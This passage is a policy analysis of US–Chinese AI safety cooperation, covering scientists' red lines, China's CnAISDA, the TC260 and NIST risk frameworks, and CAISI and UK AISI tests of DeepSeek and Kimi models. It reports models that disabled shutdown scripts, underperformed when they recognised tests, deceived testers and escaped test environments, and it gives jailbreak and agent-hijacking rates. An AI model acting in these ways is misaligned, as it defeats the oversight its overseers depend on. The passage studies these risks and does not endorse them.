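Evaluators can devise tests for self-copying and hacking fairly easily. The ban on seeking power is harder to apply because somebody has to decide how much is "undue". The last line affects all the others, since a model that can hide its abilities could pass every other test. The scientists did not specify the tests or say who should carry them out. They took up those questions at their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, where they called for international emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on how countries could verify each other's claims.

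Their fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories of its statement included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. They repeated the call for red lines that others could verify, and also asked for research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had treated the dangers as mostly in the future, but this time the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control.

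Their clearest practical effect in China was at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the same month as the fourth meeting, the laboratory published a framework with red lines and earlier warning levels for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. These overlap heavily with the five red lines from Beijing. It also tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against the framework. According to AI Frontiers, it ran the tests on Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI developed.

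This is better evidence of shared beliefs than any of the joint statements. Haas's theory requires experts to accept the same tests of validity, and here Chinese evaluators chose British tools to look for dangers that Chinese and Western scientists had listed together. They did so even though China did not belong to the Network and there was no agreement between governments.

The laboratory's co-author was Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and Concordia runs a safety forum at the World AI Conference. Many English-speaking readers learn about Chinese AI safety from its newsletters. It therefore connects the two communities much as Haas would expect. But it has an interest in showing that Chinese concern is growing, so its judgements deserve more caution than its reports of who said what.

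### What rivals could study together

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to discuss what safety research the world needed. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides this research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems once they are in use. Bengio helped write it, as did the American physicist Max Tegmark and two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang.

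The Singapore Consensus has a useful answer to the worry that cooperation will help a rival. Competing companies and countries can still gain by sharing some kinds of research, as aircraft manufacturers share information about accidents. Ways of measuring dangerous abilities, or of checking that a developer has kept a promise, are good candidates, more so than training methods that also make a model more useful.

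The scientists in Singapore agreed on a list of questions, which is easier than agreeing on what a model must not do. But the list may be more useful to the institutes than another warning, because a ministry can let its evaluators work on a measurement problem without first accepting that AI might cause human extinction.

### From rival bids to a launch in Paris

The British and American institutes gave Chinese scientists an example to follow. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces what happened next, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Yao and Zhang publicly argued for one the following month.

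Several groups then tried to become that institute. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national one. The Beijing group called itself "Beijing-AISI" and received a visit from UK AISI in October 2024. Its director, Yi Zeng, had shown a slide at the UN in September that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA adopted when it appeared in public at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

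CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all state-backed laboratories;
- CAICT and another of the industry ministry's think tanks, the China Center for Information Industry Development.

The local institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not on the list, although Zeng takes part through the Institute of Automation. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because it did not have to choose among institutions that all claimed expertise. The network also left open which ministry would eventually supervise advanced AI. Canada, France and India had built their institutes in a similar way. The Center for Information Industry Development is an unusual member because it has done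 little work on AI, and it may be there to represent industry.

The word order of the name suggests a similar compromise. "Safety" comes before "development" in English, and after it in Chinese.

### The people behind it, and their standing with the state

Singer and colleagues credit CnAISDA to a few well-connected "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their position to push an idea until a government adopts it. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and led the committee that wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held unofficial talks with American think tanks. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council and sits on a national committee on AI governance.

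At least some of them seem to mean what they say. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". That is as strong as anything he has signed with foreigners, and it was awkward to say to officials and investors at China's main trade fair for AI. But these experts do not always agree with their Western colleagues. In an article about the launch in Paris, Fu disagreed with Bengio, who has warned about releasing powerful open-source models. She argued that open-source models can be safer because outsiders can find their faults, a position that also suits Chinese developers.

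Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget at the association, and its website existed only in English. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. It did not test models, although several of its members did. Fu said that it had government support, but no official confirmed this for months. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said publicly that the members had set it up "with the support of the government".

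It is harder to show that the group has changed what China's leaders think. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, two months after the launch in Paris, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that CnAISDA's experts may have influence. However, the scientist who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had not previously spoken in public about extreme risks. In July he warned that AI which controlled its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". If he told the leaders the same thing in April, they heard it from someone outside the group. That would suggest the concern had spread well beyond the people who sign international statements, but it would also weaken the case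 for CnAISDA's influence.

### The 2026 World AI Conference

The association ran the 2025 conference's first plenary session devoted to safety. Yu, CAICT's president, warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. CAICT's long report four months later did not mention these dangers, which suggests that its president's speeches do not always reflect its work.

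In July 2026 Xi himself gave the opening address, and geopolitics dominated the event. DigiChina's *Forum* calls it a crucial chance for Beijing to offer the world a different model of AI development. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization there, with 29 founding countries including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes the organisation as an intergovernmental body outside the UN that shows Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. China had little reason to regret being absent from a ten-member network of institutes if it could set up a much larger organisation of its own.

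CnAISDA held a closed evening discussion of evaluation and standards that week, with more than 70 participants. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India among them. Yao described Tsinghua's work on automated tests for advanced models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as dangers, and said that shared standards and tests that others can repeat would build trust. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety.

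The subject was closer to the Network's work than anything CnAISDA had discussed in Paris, but the association still appeared as a venue for its members' research, and the tests belonged to Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. An American or British institute that wanted to compare results would do better to approach one of them, or CAICT, than the association that represents them abroad. American law complicates such contact, however. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, and American researchers may now hesitate to work with it.

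### Shared concern or display

Some evidence does suggest that CnAISDA is mainly for show. It debuted at a foreign summit with an English website. The English version of its founding document proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes early warnings but doesn't mention thresholds. Both versions mention red lines, so the idea wasn't hidden from Chinese readers, but the English version makes the firmer promise. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the group, also think the government supports it mostly because China wants a part in international discussions.

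A wish to impress foreigners does not explain CAICT's tests of coding models. CAICT published the results in Chinese and rated most of the models it tested from three leading Chinese developers as medium or high risk, which did not improve the country's image. Nor does it explain the growth of safety research, since a government does not need hundreds of technical papers to make a good impression at summits. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a podcaster's visit, cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese papers on AI safety rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Chinese AI research grew quickly in general, so safety's share of it may have risen much less.

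Developers have begun to act on some of the same concerns. Headlines from October 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on hacking in Moonshot's Kimi models. Moonshot had signed neither version of the Chinese pledge by July 2025, so other pressures, such as foreign criticism or fear of new rules, may matter more than signing the pledge.

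The most likely explanation is that Chinese scientists share much of their foreign colleagues' concern and the government finds them useful abroad. These motives can support each other for a while. Fu and Yao got a national platform, and Beijing got respected people to send to meetings. The motives would conflict if the scientists asked for something that slowed Chinese AI companies. CnAISDA and CAICT have mostly avoided this so far, since the 2025 commitments set no threshold at which a company must stop, and CAICT ranks loss of control below problems already costing businesses money. If CAICT's new platform tested a leading Chinese model for the dangers on the scientists' list, and the developer then delayed its release, that would be much harder to dismiss as a display.

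## US and Chinese official lists of AI risks

TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration, writes China's official list of AI risks; CAICT and CnAISDA do not. The nearest US equivalent is NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Companies don't have to follow either document, but standards writers and regulators refer to both, so the documents are a fairly good guide to what each government will endorse.

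### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) came out on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so it applies to a bank's lending software as much as to a chatbot. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and divides the work of dealing with risk into four functions. A hospital that wanted AI to sort messages from patients might apply them like this:

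- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the system and what rules staff must follow.
- **Map:** Staff work out how people will use it and who could get hurt, such as a patient whose urgent message ends up at the bottom of the pile.
- **Measure:** They test how often this happens, and whether it happens more to some groups of patients than to others.
- **Manage:** They decide which problems to fix first, keep watching the system once it is running, and switch it off if they have to.

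The hospital also decides how much risk it will accept, because NIST doesn't set a limit. The 2023 framework is a method for drawing up a list of risks. NIST published its own list on 26 July 2024, in a companion "profile" for generative AI, which also suggests more than 200 actions. The 12 risks on the list include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful bias, false statements that a model presents as fact, damage to the environment, and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

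The White House soon objected to parts of that list. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice at the head of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is still revising the framework. Meanwhile, it has been adding material on security. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. It had already drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which covers how to secure AI systems, how to use AI for defence, and how to defend against attackers who use AI, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

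### Three versions of the Chinese framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week.

| Version | Date | Main categories | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Inherent risks, application risks | – |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | Open-source models, effects on jobs, five grades of risk |
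| 3.0 | September 2026 | The same three | AI agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as bad training data. Application risks come from how people use it. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as unemployment or heavy use of electricity and water.

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre produced version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's acknowledgements include many of the country's leading technical organisations and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 worked on version 3.0 with companies and with a research academy and a technical centre that both specialise in cyberspace policy, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

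These bodies are much closer to a regulator than NIST is. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, described version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the Cyberspace Administration also had a bureaucratic motive, because the yearly updates kept it influential when it had become cautious about issuing new binding rules.

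Version 2.0 introduced the grading method. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, assessors consider where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is, and then rate the risk on a scale from low to "extremely serious". TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt the scale, and ten days later invited organisations to help write a formal standard for it.

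The method is better suited to products than to the dangers that worried the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai. A mediocre system that helps to run thousands of hospitals would probably, and rightly, get a high risk grade. But a very capable model that its developer has not yet released has no users and no specific application, so only its intelligence would raise its grade. NIST's method has a similar weakness because it lets each organisation choose its own limit. Neither government has written down a level of ability at which a developer must stop.

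### Five risks side by side

The table compares NIST's 2023 framework and 2024 profile with the three versions of the Chinese framework. Most of the Chinese entries come from the full text of version 1.0 (TC260, 2024), and the changes made since then come from the later versions.

| Risk | Country | Cause named | Evidence asked for | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | US | AI makes it easier to find software flaws, write malicious code and deceive people | Regular tests of hacking ability, planned before developing a highly capable model; simulated attacks | Ordinary security measures; approval before release |
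| | China | AI lowers the skill an attacker needs; since 2026, also agents that attack on their own | General safety tests, including in simulated environments | Limit services and remove features that people might abuse |
| CBRN misuse | US | Easier access to weapons information and design skills | Regular tests, as for hacking; checks of training data | Approval before release; a plan to halt development |
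| | China | Weapons knowledge in training data and in material that a model can look up | General safety tests | Keep sensitive data out of training; trace how people use the system |
| Loss of control | US | No separate entry | Monitoring of whether a system behaves as intended | A way to override or switch off the system |
| | China | In 2024, a future AI that seeks power; by 2026, also existing models that break rules to reach a goal | Continuous testing in realistic settings | Human control at critical stages; "circuit breakers" |
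| Bias | US | Society's existing inequalities, unrepresentative data, human misjudgement | Comparison of results across groups of people | Better data, review and correction |
| | China | Developers' own preferences, poor data | Assessment of models and sampling of training data | Filter the data and check the outputs |
| Political content | US | Misinformation, as a threat to "information integrity" | Fact-checking and tests of where content came from | Labels and records of origin |
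| | China | Content that threatens "ideological security"; foreign "cognitive warfare" | Tests to detect AI-generated content and untrue outputs | Regulate outputs according to law; label them |

The US and Chinese lists match most closely on hacking and weapons. For both risks, the two governments describe the same kind of attacker, an amateur whom AI has made more capable. Their remedies for the weapons risk both include checking training data for dangerous knowledge. The Chinese description became more detailed in version 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes that version's warning that extremists could combine what a model learned in training with what it retrieves from other sources.

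They differ on how to gather evidence of these risks. The American profile recommends specific tests for weapons and hacking, while version 1.0 has only general advice on testing, such as setting clear objectives and writing detailed reports. A Chinese company could follow all of this advice without checking whether its model can explain how to culture a pathogen. The American tests are harder to share, however. Since April 2024, the US nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret setting, according to Asia Society.

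The Chinese text covers loss of control much more fully than the US one. Version 1.0 listed it last among the ethical risks, after social discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It described a future in which an AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from people. Version 2.0 kept that possibility and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies.

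The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats part of the problem as a fault in existing models. Its list of inherent risks includes models that gain access without permission, deceive their testers, hide their true abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The breakout closely resembles the OpenAI incident that the UN's scientific panel examined that same month. Chinese officials have apparently gone beyond agreeing on a label and accepted evidence from foreign companies and researchers as relevant to their own policy.

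This also makes the evidence they ask for harder to obtain. TC260 notes that a model that games its tests casts doubt on whether safety tests work. An official at a Cyberspace Administration centre admitted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. One of the drafting bodies wants companies to assess themselves, outsiders to check their work, and regulators to carry out spot checks, which would be stricter than NIST's arrangement.

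The two governments may struggle to agree on tests for bias, even though both blame it on poor data and want developers to compare how a model treats different people. TC260 lists discrimination by ethnicity, religion, nationality and region, among other things. A test of whether a model ranks Uyghur and Han job applicants equally would fit the wording of both documents, but Beijing seems very unlikely to propose it. An American administration that wants references to diversity removed from NIST's framework may not want such tests either.

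The US and Chinese lists differ most on political content. American officials who wrote about misinformation worried about whether people could tell what was true. TC260 shares that concern but adds threats to ideological security and to the social system, which even true statements can pose. Better measurement would not resolve this difference, because an American and a Chinese evaluator could agree on exactly what a model had written about the Communist Party and still disagree about whether the model had failed.

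### Same words, different dangers

Like *anquan*, which has a double meaning, "loss of control" is hard to translate because the Chinese documents use it in at least three ways. In version 1.0 it can mean a breakdown, such as when a system used in transport or medicine fails after an attack. The 2025 version has a heading on "loss of control" over knowledge of weapons, which English-speaking diplomats would call proliferation. The term can also mean AI escaping human direction, which is how Bengio and the UN panel use it.

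Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from a Tsinghua University centre for security and strategy, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. It started from the ordinary meaning of the Chinese word and identified two conditions, that a thing no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes and that people can no longer steer it. A self-driving car with a faulty sensor could meet both, so an American negotiator who offered to cooperate on loss of control might get a reply about road safety.

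The term "supply chain" causes a more political misunderstanding. In the American profile, it refers to the risk that a company builds its product from other people's data, models and software without knowing what is wrong with them. All three of TC260's documents also cover flawed components, but versions 1.0 and 3.0 add the danger that "certain countries" will use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off the supply of chips and software. The United States is obviously the main country meant. So China's official list of AI safety risks includes American export controls, which the US government regards as a way to make the United States safer. If the two governments promised to reduce the risks on each other's lists, the United States would have to give up one of its main policies towards Chinese AI.

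### How categories travel

NIST has tried to make its categories easy for other governments to use. It publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework with the corresponding parts of another document. It produced one with Singapore in 2023, so that a company using Singapore's AI Verify tests could see which of NIST's recommendations it had already followed. Japan's AI safety institute translated NIST's framework and worked on crosswalks to Japan's guidelines for business. Crosswalks save companies from doing the same paperwork twice, and officials who write them have to work out where similar phrases mean different things.

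NIST has not produced a crosswalk with the Chinese framework. Language is not the obstacle, because TC260 publishes its own official English translation. A private research group could draw up a useful crosswalk in a few weeks, but it would have no authority with either government, and the rows for political content and supply chains would mostly be blank or poorly matched.

The United States and China meet in SC 42, the joint AI standards committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An American body provides its secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair, Wael Diab, then worked for Huawei. Its members have agreed on a common vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on managing AI risk (23894) and a standard for how an organisation should run its AI work (42001).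 NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the vocabulary, and has mapped its framework to the risk guidance and the organisational standard.

China adopted 42001 as a national standard in 2024. This links the two systems officially but indirectly, since a Chinese company that follows 42001 can look up the matching parts of NIST's framework. The matching parts mostly cover routine management, such as who is responsible, which records to keep and when to review a system. None of the three international standards sets a test for whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

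The United States and China also compete over AI standards. China's guide to AI standards for industry, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), aims to seize an early lead in developing the AI industry. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI refer to American dominance in the same field. Engineers from the two countries can still agree on a definition, and have done so, but each delegation has reasons to prefer the wording its own companies already use.

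### A case of borrowing

One passage in version 1.0 is too close to President Biden's executive order of October 2023 to be a coincidence. The order defined the models of greatest concern partly by what they might do. The first example was making it much easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyber operations against "a wide range of potential targets" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws.

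Eleven months later, TC260 warned that AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as missiles, much easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use". It then warned of attacks on "a wide range of potential targets" through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting". Both documents list the two dangers in the same order and in largely the same words, and both use the term "dual-use".

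TC260 doesn't cite the order and may have taken the wording from another document that had copied it. It added missiles, left out the third American example, a model that evades human control by deception, and wrote its own account of uncontrollable AI elsewhere. But it must have been working, directly or indirectly, from an American description of the danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its warning about weapons was still recognisable in the Chinese framework that September.

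Apart from this passage, the frameworks look more like parallel work. TC260 pairs each risk with a technical countermeasure, whereas NIST describes how an organisation should make decisions, and neither structure seems to come from the other. NIST cannot have borrowed from the Chinese framework in these documents, because it published its own framework more than a year and a half before version 1.0 of TC260's, and its profile six weeks before. American influence is also hard to separate from more general international influence. CAICT wrote in a December 2024 report on AI risk that it had drawn on international initiatives and on the experience of several economies. Governments that read the same research and worry about the same terrorist threats will produce similar lists without copying each other.

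People who are not officials now spread some of the risk categories. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform built by Concordia AI that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It applies the same four categories to American and Chinese models. In March 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, gathered experts from the OECD, UNESCO, CAICT and elsewhere to plan a report on where the world agrees and disagrees about AI risk. Yi Zeng chaired the meeting, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, helps to lead the programme.

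### Whether shared categories lead to shared policy

The US and Chinese lists overlap most clearly on the danger that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but after more than two years the two countries have no common rule on it. Both governments have listed this danger since 2024, in similar and sometimes identical language, yet neither framework requires developers to test for it. The American order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that concentrates on hacking. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but, as Concordia AI noted, not AI's other contributions to such weapons.

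China's own record helps to explain why. Version 1.0 of the framework included both the labelling of AI-generated content and the risk of AI-assisted weapons. Labelling quickly became a requirement, since it suited a government that already wanted to control what people see online. The standards under the framework have been slower to address extreme risks. TC260's 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. If listing a risk leads to action this slowly within one bureaucracy, it probably won't be enough to make two rival governments act.

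Labelling is also the closest the two lists come to a shared remedy. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argued in a commentary cited by Jiang that China's approach to labelling and tracing content was in line with those of the United States and the European Union. Both lists recommend labelling, but NIST suggests it to help people judge what is true, while in China it is a legal duty that also helps officials identify who posted something. American and Chinese engineers could work together on watermarks for years before this difference mattered.

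Lists this long may not commit anyone to anything. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and ask how the Party ranks them, since control of political content has driven China's binding rules so far. With so many risks listed, Chinese diplomats can emphasise export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries, while American diplomats emphasise hacking, and both can claim to be discussing AI safety. The Berlin climate meeting showed that the choice of categories can be a negotiating position.

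The usual reply is that negotiators need a starting point. An American official who raises AI-assisted bioweapons with a Chinese counterpart can point to a Chinese document that names the same risk, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as a foreign trick to slow China down. Asia Society's analysts think weapons might be the easiest early topic for technical exchange, because neither government wants AI to help third parties build them. They consider hacking more sensitive, because the United States has accused China of breaking into American infrastructure and stealing American technology.

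The reply is convincing for weapons but much less so for the list as a whole. It is somewhat stronger because the framework was probably not written to please foreigners. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. It was released at a domestic event, and a week later China promoted a different initiative at the United Nations, about spreading AI through the economy. Although they saw no groundwork for any particular international agreement, an entry that officials wrote for their own bureaucracy is better evidence of their beliefs than one they wrote for a summit.

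Negotiators would make more progress by taking a single risk and agreeing on the evidence for it, which is where the two lists differ most. For weapons, they would need to agree on what a model has to do in a test before both sides call it dangerous. They could begin with harmless stand-ins for the real procedures, since neither side will show the other its classified questions.

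## US government tests of Chinese models

The American and Chinese lists of AI risks both include hacking, but neither specifies a test that the other government has agreed to accept. CAISI has still tested Chinese models. It rarely needs permission, because Chinese developers publish the trained parameters of many of their best models, so anyone can run them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models, and to assess how widely people use foreign AI systems and who is ahead in the international competition. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 argument for limiting the use of Chinese models, counts five CAISI reports on these models since January 2025.

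### DeepSeek in September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

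- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.
- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
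- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 per cent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI found that three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were weaker than their American rivals and easier to misuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had not tested any models from outside the US and China, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. Tom's Hardware also pointed out, in *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2.

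Politicians controlled the timing as well as the presentation. According to the Just Security article, whose writer had led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

Later reports were more technical in tone and included some findings favourable to Chinese models. In December 2025 CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi scored 93.1 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 40 per cent, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5.

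CAISI also measured how often each model agreed with Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking did so about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese, as often as R1-0528, but only 7 per cent of the time in English, and hardly at all in Spanish and Arabic. The Kimi results don't fit the Just Security article's claim that CAISI has found this agreement increasing with every new Chinese model, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin.

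The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) released on 1 May, shows how much depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old. CAISI concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of the scores behind that conclusion, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
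|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 did nearly as well as the American models in mathematics and science, but much worse on hacking and on the two tests whose questions are not public. One explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that contains the answers to public tests. Another is that CAISI's private tests happen to cover things that American developers have worked on harder. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst, but the choice still involved judgment.

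To turn the scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times V4's. CAISI then compares V4 with the trend in American models over time.

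The method combines a model's abilities into one number, weighting hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning equally. If CAISI had given mathematics more weight, V4 would have looked closer to the American models. UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for the best downloadable models doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months, because it covered only hacking and used different comparisons.

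CAISI took some care to be fair. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It warned readers that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budgets. It also reported a result that reflected well on DeepSeek, that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

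### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing its parameters. The assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking and rests on two tests.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. It might only crash the program, or it might also read and change the program's memory and finally run code of its choosing, which gives an attacker control of the target.

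The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers. The model begins with access to the network and has to work through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws through which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
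| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Until then, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the most capable downloadable model for hacking. Kimi K3 was clearly better, though still clearly behind the leading American models. It completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had managed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

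They also noted several limitations. The results were preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models, which used more tasks and covered more kinds of hacking. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a route to the end.

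The institutes had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, though the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The American models are therefore better at hacking in a laboratory, but a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3, which will attempt the attacks and which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded it. Officials in Washington could correctly cite the scores to show that China is behind, or the safeguards to show that Chinese models are the more urgent danger.

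### What a Chinese laboratory could accept

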